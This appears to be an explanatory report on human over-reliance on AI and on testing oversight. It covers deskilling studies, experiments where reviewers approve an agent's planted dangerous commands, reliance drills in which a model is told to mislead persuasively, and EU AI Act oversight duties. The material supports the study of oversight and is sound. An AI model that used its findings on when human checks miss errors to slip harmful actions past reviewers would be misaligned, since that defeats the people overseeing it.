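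Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a difference remained after statistical adjustment.

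Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the decline, but something other than AI might. Doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, detection may have varied with the season, or detection may already have been declining.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a quicker measure that doesn't need laboratory confirmation.

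| Share of patients with a growth found | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the results are uncertain enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%, a loss almost as large as the Polish one. AI also hadn't improved these doctors' detection, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

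The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average. Ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. An earlier study found that doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when AI marked polyps for them, and a habit like that might fade faster than a lost skill would return. Even a temporary loss would matter if a hospital's AI failed for a day, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

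Two other studies also suggest no loss of skill. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady over three years, although natural improvement could again have hidden a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it studied only six doctors. Overall, the evidence gives hospitals a reason to keep measuring unaided detection but doesn't establish that AI erodes it.

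### Learning to program with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with an unfamiliar task. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and randomly assigned them to work on two Trio tasks with or without an AI assistant. The assistant, built on GPT-4o, could write complete solutions. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, and then all took a quiz without AI.

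The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The largest difference was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code, the skill most relevant to checking an AI's work. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which may be how they learned to diagnose them.

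The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, which could be due to chance. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six ways of using it:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
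| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI, but the 86% comes from two people. Those who asked only about concepts took just 2.5 minutes longer than those who delegated everything. People chose their own way of working, and Anthropic doesn't claim that their choices caused the scores. Someone may have repeatedly asked the assistant to fix her code because she was already struggling to understand it.

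Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years, so the result isn't confined to beginners. It applies only to learning something new. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would remain a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with a current coding agent, because users don't have to ask it as many questions, but they did not test one.

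In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

Research on other skills also suggests that the type of help matters. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school students in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In another trial, 968 participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and their skill improved substantially. The trials differed in subject as well as method, so comparing them doesn't prove that doing the work oneself caused the better result.

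*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people used AI more when asking cost less. Those who asked for help did worse than the others once the AI was gone. But weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this comparison, like the one between the six patterns in the programming study, can't show that using AI caused the worse performance.

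An employer may be unable to see such differences in skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users could get AI help on the site, but not in two supervised international contests. The records are consistent with the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI to support their practice and excluded those who used it to replace practice. Both kinds of user could submit the same work on the website.

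### From reliance to weaker checking

These results raise the possibility of a feedback loop. People who rely on AI get less practice, so they lose skill or never acquire it. They then catch fewer of the AI's errors and rely on it more, because they are less able to do the work or judge it themselves.

The evidence is strongest for the first link, but it covers only short periods. Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiment shows that people can learn less with AI in a session of about an hour. The colonoscopy studies cover existing skills over months or years, but they lack random assignment and their results conflict.

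The evidence that weaker skill leads people to miss AI errors is less direct. Shen and Tamkin tested whether people could find faults in code, but not whether they would notice those faults in an assistant's answer during real work. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often than very experienced radiologists did. The experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show that a person who loses skill will miss more errors, as the loop requires.

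None of these studies measured whether people rely on AI more after their checking gets worse. The rise in developers' willingness to delegate is consistent with the loop, but it could also be a reasonable response to better agents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more and regularly measure their unaided skill, their ability to catch AI errors and how much they delegate.

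Improvements in AI could make up for users' loss of skill at catching errors, or they could fall short. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 100 tasks and its user catches 8, so 2 get through. A new version makes only 5 errors, but the user is out of practice and catches half of them, so 2.5 get through on average. If the new version made only 1 error, fewer errors would get through than at the start, even if the user stopped checking.

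## How to test an interface, and what regulators require

A company whose staff approve an AI agent's actions needs to know how often they would stop a dangerous one. It can't learn this from its ordinary records, because dangerous actions are rare and nobody records the ones that go unnoticed. An experiment on the company's own interface can measure this, and can also show whether a new design works better.

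### The steps of a test

Suppose the agent maintains a customer database, and each permission prompt shows only the raw command. A designer proposes a new prompt that also lists the records the command will change.

The company should begin by naming the harm it wants to prevent, here the permanent loss of customer records. A specific harm, unlike a general aim such as "less over-trust", determines which actions count as dangerous and how much worse one mistake is than another.

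A test also needs participants who resemble the real users and do the real job under the usual deadlines. Most research falls short. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople, and about 45% set tasks that did not match the participants' expertise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly describes research on overseeing AI as mostly conceptual work or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The setting can change the result. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that researchers discovered only by going there.

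The company should compare four arrangements, assigning testers to them at random:

- People do the job without the agent, which shows whether the agent helps at all.
- The agent works without human approval, which shows whether the human check reduces harm. This needs no testers.
- People approve the agent's actions through the current prompt.
- People approve them through the new prompt.

A team that runs only the last two could find that the new prompt beats the old one but miss that both do worse than the agent alone. This can happen because reviewers can add errors as well as remove them.

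Each tester then answers a series of mostly harmless requests, one of which the researchers have replaced with a dangerous command that cannot run. The researchers should choose its position at random for each tester, so that differences between testers can't explain a decline over the session.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, and the best source for them is a log of its past mistakes. Researchers who invent errors tend to insert something false, but systems also leave things out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He did not measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything might have scored well.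 A test of people should therefore include harmless requests, some of which look odd, or participants will learn that anything odd is a planted error.

The proportion of dangerous requests in a test also affects how well reviewers do. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms, which means they are less ready to report a target. A test in which half the requests are dangerous will therefore make reviewers look more vigilant than they are at work.

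The researchers should record wrong acceptances as a share of the bad requests, wrong rejections as a share of the good ones, the severity of each mistake, the time people take and their confidence in each decision. They should also set the standard for success in advance, because a company that sets it after seeing the results can easily persuade itself that the design it has already paid for passed. Suppose the new prompt raises the share of dangerous requests that people catch from 13.6% to 25%, but also raises needless stops from 1% to 2% of harmless requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, there will be about 88 extra needless stops for each extra catch. That may be acceptable for commands that delete customer records but too many for commands that rename a file.

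### What each measure misses

Many studies rely on a single number that would hide much of this. Suppose testers use three interfaces to review the same 100 outputs, 90 correct and 10 wrong. Whenever they reject a wrong output, they find the right answer, and whenever they reject a correct one, they replace it with a wrong one.

| | Interface A | Interface B | Interface C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted, out of 90 | 90 | 84 | 78 |
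| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Final accuracy | 92% | 92% | 80% |

A and B have the same final accuracy, a measure that 16 of the 22 experiments reported. But people using A accept four times as many of the AI's errors as people using B, who reject six correct outputs. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, A is about three times as harmful as B. B and C have the same agreement rate, although C is much worse.

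The rate at which people switch from their own first answer to the AI's can also mislead, unless researchers count switches to correct and wrong answers separately. Reliance loss and discrimination loss make better use of the same data but are harder to calculate. In many products, users never give a first answer.

Trust questionnaires measure how much people say they trust a system. One of the best known, by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000), asks people to rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I am wary of the system". A high average indicates over-trust only if the system doesn't deserve that much trust, which the questionnaire doesn't measure. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

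A questionnaire can still help explain a result. If testers miss most of the dangerous commands and also report low trust, the company should look for the cause in their workload or in the prompt.

Interfaces built on language models are harder to test. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice. They propose additional measures, including whether users open sources, whether the model's early suggestions shape later decisions, and how far the user's final text differs from the model's draft.

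The amount people edit an AI's draft can be a misleading measure of how well they check it. One doctor might rewrite every sentence of a letter to a patient but leave in a wrong dose, while another changes only the digit needed to correct it. Testers can detect this difference by planting a wrong dose in the draft and recording whether each doctor corrects it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to look at outcomes, such as whether the user achieved her goal, because many uses of language models have no correct answer. They suggest that a person has over-relied on the model if she relies on it and doesn't get the outcome she wanted. This brings luck back into the definition, because it would wrongly count someone who follows the model's sound career advice and then loses her job in a recession. Outcomes are worth recording, especially weeks later, but researchers need a comparison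 group to show what the model contributed to them.

### How many testers it takes

In Anthropic's experiment with a planted command, 13.6% of testers refused it. Suppose the company expects its new prompt to raise this to 25%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement if it is real (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference, in either direction, if there is none (a two-sided 5% test). If each tester sees one planted command, the number needed in each group is:

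n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.136, p₂ is 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.193. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The numerator is about 2.43 and the denominator about 0.013, so the company needs about 187 testers per group, or 374 in total for the two prompts.

The difference between the two rates appears squared in the bottom line, so small improvements are expensive to detect:

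| Catch rate with the new prompt | Testers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 25 |
| 25% | about 187 |
| 20% | about 535 |

A company with 50 developers can therefore find out whether a prompt transforms their performance, but has little chance of detecting a modest improvement.

A realistic test takes more of the testers' time because planted requests must be rare. If 1 request in 50 is planted, each tester must answer 50 requests to see one, and the 187 testers in a group answer 9,350 in all. At ten seconds each, that takes 26 hours of their time. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, they answer 187,000 requests and need about 520 hours. The company could limit each tester to 100 requests, but then only one in ten would see a planted request, and each group would need 1,870 testers.

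Planting several errors per person reduces the number of testers needed, but by less than it seems, because a careful person tends to catch most of the errors and a careless person few. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of planted errors per person and ρ is how strongly one person's results resemble each other. With five errors each and a ρ of 0.3, the company would need about 83 testers per group, compared with 38 if the results were independent. Planting five errors also makes people suspicious, and a tester who has just caught one dangerous command will look harder at the next request.

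### Planting errors in live work

Airports have used planted errors on the job for many years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake and, if so, shows the bag again without it. Regulators in many countries require the technique, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, officers at many airports who find too few fakes must take further training and pass a test before they return to screening.

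Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), examined almost 1.2 million of these events from 728 officers at one European airport. The fakes appeared in 2.9% of images. Officers who found a larger share of them also did better when auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with about 1.5 times the odds of passing a smuggling test. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure performance that matters on the job.

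The scores still overstated how well officers detected smuggled items, because officers found a larger share of the fakes. The fakes may have been too easy to recognise. In Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, officers judged that 34% of fake images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Officers who learn to spot these flaws may get better at finding fakes but not real guns.

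Judging individual officers takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. In the first six months, an officer had to see 93 fakes for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups, and 357 for a reliability of 0.9. Four years later, the figures were 189 and 728. The average score had risen by then, so officers were harder to tell apart. They may have improved or come to recognize the stored images.

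The numbers would differ for someone who approves an agent's actions, but they give an idea of the scale. If she reviewed 50 requests a day and 2.9% of them contained planted errors, she would see 100 planted errors in about 14 working weeks. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would take about eight years. Planted errors at realistic rates can therefore show how well an interface works across a large staff, but they can hardly ever show that one employee is careless. Buser and colleagues advise that a score should have a reliability of at least 0.8 before it has consequences for anyone.

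*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the method with AI assistants. In a "reliance drill", an organisation secretly adds mistakes to the AI's output, either by editing it by hand or by instructing the model to mislead, and checks whether the user reports them. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, receives a hidden instruction to be as convincing as possible and then gives the wrong cause for a heart sound that it usually explains correctly.

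Errors written to persuade may be harder to spot than a model's accidental ones, so such a drill could overstate how many ordinary errors people miss. Hunter and colleagues also define over-reliance as following advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. A drill can show that a medical student accepted a wrong diagnosis, but not that she would have found the right one without the AI. Testing that would require other students to attempt the same case unaided.

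Planting errors is ethically difficult because an error may do real damage if nobody catches it. This is fairly easy to prevent when the error is an agent's command, because the company can make sure that the command won't run, but harder when it is a false diagnosis. Hunter and colleagues suggest that a manager could time drills to avoid emergencies, or that doctors could have the right to suspend them. In nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also recommend talking with each user afterwards, since someone who missed a planted error may start rejecting good advice or switch to an AI tool that her employer doesn't monitor.

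Staff may still object to being tested with fictional cases. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* reports a survey on inserting fictional patients into radiologists' daily work. Of the 153 who replied, 44% thought it a bad idea and 31% a good one. Their concerns included losing time for real patients (89%), legal liability (72%) and discipline (67%). Only a tenth of those invited responded, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the concerns are reasonable. An employer could address several of them by announcing that fictional patients will appear, without saying when, and by using the results only to judge the interface, never the individual. This would also make it harder to blame the operator for a bad design.

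Organisations that don't want to deceive their staff can study real errors instead of planting them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of human review each AI-written output received, and whether any defects were found during the review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. Unlike with planted errors, the company doesn't know the total number of defects, so these records can overstate the share that reviewers catch. If reviewers find 20 defects and 5 more surface later, they seem to have caught 80%, but if another 25 remain undiscovered, they caught only 40%.

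### New designs, new models and simulated users

People may read a new prompt carefully just because it is new. A one-hour test can't distinguish this from a lasting improvement, so the company should keep some staff on the old prompt for several weeks and then compare the two groups again. Help can also stop being useful as people get better at a task with practice, which happened in the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind.

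Updating the model can also invalidate earlier test results. Some interface features, such as the impersonal hedge in the Copilot experiment, help only while the AI is often wrong, so an interface that passed its test with an error-prone model could do harm with a better one. The better model's remaining errors may also be harder to notice.

The National Academies recommend routinely collecting feedback from users, including after software updates. Feedback alone isn't enough, because users can't report errors they haven't noticed. But repeating a test with 374 people after every update would be impractical for most companies. A reasonable compromise is to measure the model's own errors after each update, which needs no testers, and to repeat the test with people when the rate or type of error has clearly changed.

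Companies may hope to save money by having a language model stand in for the user. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how cheap such an experiment can be. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives short financial briefs in which one figure may be wrong, for instance because it belongs to another company. The reviewer can look up the original statements, and a server counts the lookups to measure how much the reviewer checks. According to the paper, the results are not direct evidence about people.

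That caution is justified because a simulated user who judged commands as well as Anthropic's automated check did would make almost any prompt look safe. Simulated users also don't get bored or impatient to finish, as people do. Before a company relies on them, it should test whether they reproduce known results from people, including the low refusal rate and its decline over a session.

A more modest use of simulated reviewers is to find faults in the test itself. Partway through the financial experiment, three company names turned out to contain an invisible formatting character that made every lookup of those companies fail. It is better to discover such a fault with simulated reviewers than after paying 374 people.

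### Microsoft's framework for product teams

Few product teams have the time or training to design such experiments from scratch. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (2025) gives them a procedure for generative AI products that draw on a reliable source, such as a company database.

The team first estimates the risk by asking what mistakes the AI makes, how often, how hard they are to spot, what would happen if users accepted them, and which users are most likely to do so. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that would follow if users accepted a mistake. The team then works towards three goals: giving users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signalling when they should check its output, and making checking easier. For each goal, the framework lists possible features and ways to assess them.

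This is a useful starting point. The questions about risk lead a team to name a harm and a user, which many published experiments never do. The maze experiments support the goal of making checking easier, and Microsoft warns teams that their remedies may backfire.

It is much weaker as a test. For easier checking, it recommends usability testing that measures accuracy, time and satisfaction, but it doesn't recommend a comparison group or planted errors, or set any standard that a product must meet. Several of its questions are about whether the interface has "effective" messages about the AI's limits. A team could easily answer yes after confirming only that users understood the messages, but a clear message can still fail, as Skitka's "Verify" prompt did. Satisfaction is also a risky measure, because users can prefer the design that protects them less.

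Nearly all of the framework's questions are also about rejecting incorrect outputs, even though Microsoft describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct ones too. A team that followed the questions closely could add many warnings to its product and never learn how many correct answers its users were rejecting. The framework would be a sound first stage if the team then ran a comparison like the one described above.

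### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Microsoft's framework is voluntary, but Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

Companies that develop such systems must design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be in proportion to those risks and to the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

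- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically or too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

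These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, many of the systems in the research on agents will fall outside Article 14. An ordinary coding assistant is not on the high-risk list, and the Act doesn't cover systems, such as missile defences, that are used only for military purposes.

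The Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, and it is right to treat the interface as part of oversight. But for automation bias, it requires only that people be enabled to "remain aware" of it, and awareness doesn't reliably lead people to catch errors. Teaching Skitka's students about automation errors prevented only some of those errors. A company might argue that a training slide and an on-screen warning satisfy this part of the article, even if its users still accept nearly every error.

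The general duty is more demanding, because a system that people can't oversee effectively doesn't comply, whatever warnings it includes. However, Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, no limit on wrong rejections and no method for measuring either. Technical standards or regulators' guidance could supply these. Until they do, two companies could interpret "effectively" very differently and both believe they were obeying the law.

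### Whether a duty of oversight can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. Much of the evidence, he argues, shows that people can't do what the policies expect of them, such as judging how good an algorithm's advice is and overriding it when it is wrong. Oversight of this kind therefore leaves a flawed algorithm uncorrected but makes it easier to defend, because the agency can point to the official who makes the final decision, and that official can take the blame when something goes wrong. An agency might then adopt a system that it would have had to reject without the promise of human oversight.

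The law could require agencies to show that their reviewers catch the errors that matter. A nominal check would then fail and could no longer excuse a bad system. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, support any planned human oversight with evidence that it works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they adopt the system.

Such a duty is practical where outputs can be judged right or wrong. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that reviewers catch at least 80% of dangerous outputs. The agency meets that standard if it plants one error for each of 14 randomly chosen reviewers and all 14 catch theirs. But reviewers who catch 90% of errors would pass this test less than a quarter of the time. With 100 reviewers, the pass mark is about 87, and reviewers with that same 90% catch rate would pass nearly nine times in ten. Anthropic's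 testers would have no realistic chance of passing either test. Airport security already has a version of this duty, since officers must find a minimum share of planted threats to keep screening bags.

The proof would have to cover wrong rejections as well, or an agency could pass by training its reviewers to reject everything. It would also expire when the model changed. Someone other than the vendor should choose the planted errors, because a vendor that chose them could make the test easy.

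A duty of proof answers only part of Green's objection. It deals with checks that don't work, but he also objects that oversight draws attention away from whether an agency should use the algorithm at all. If a system predicts which defendants will be arrested again, a test could show that judges notice when the system has misread a criminal record, but not that a court should decide someone's liberty based on that prediction. An agency that had passed the test might find that question easier to avoid.
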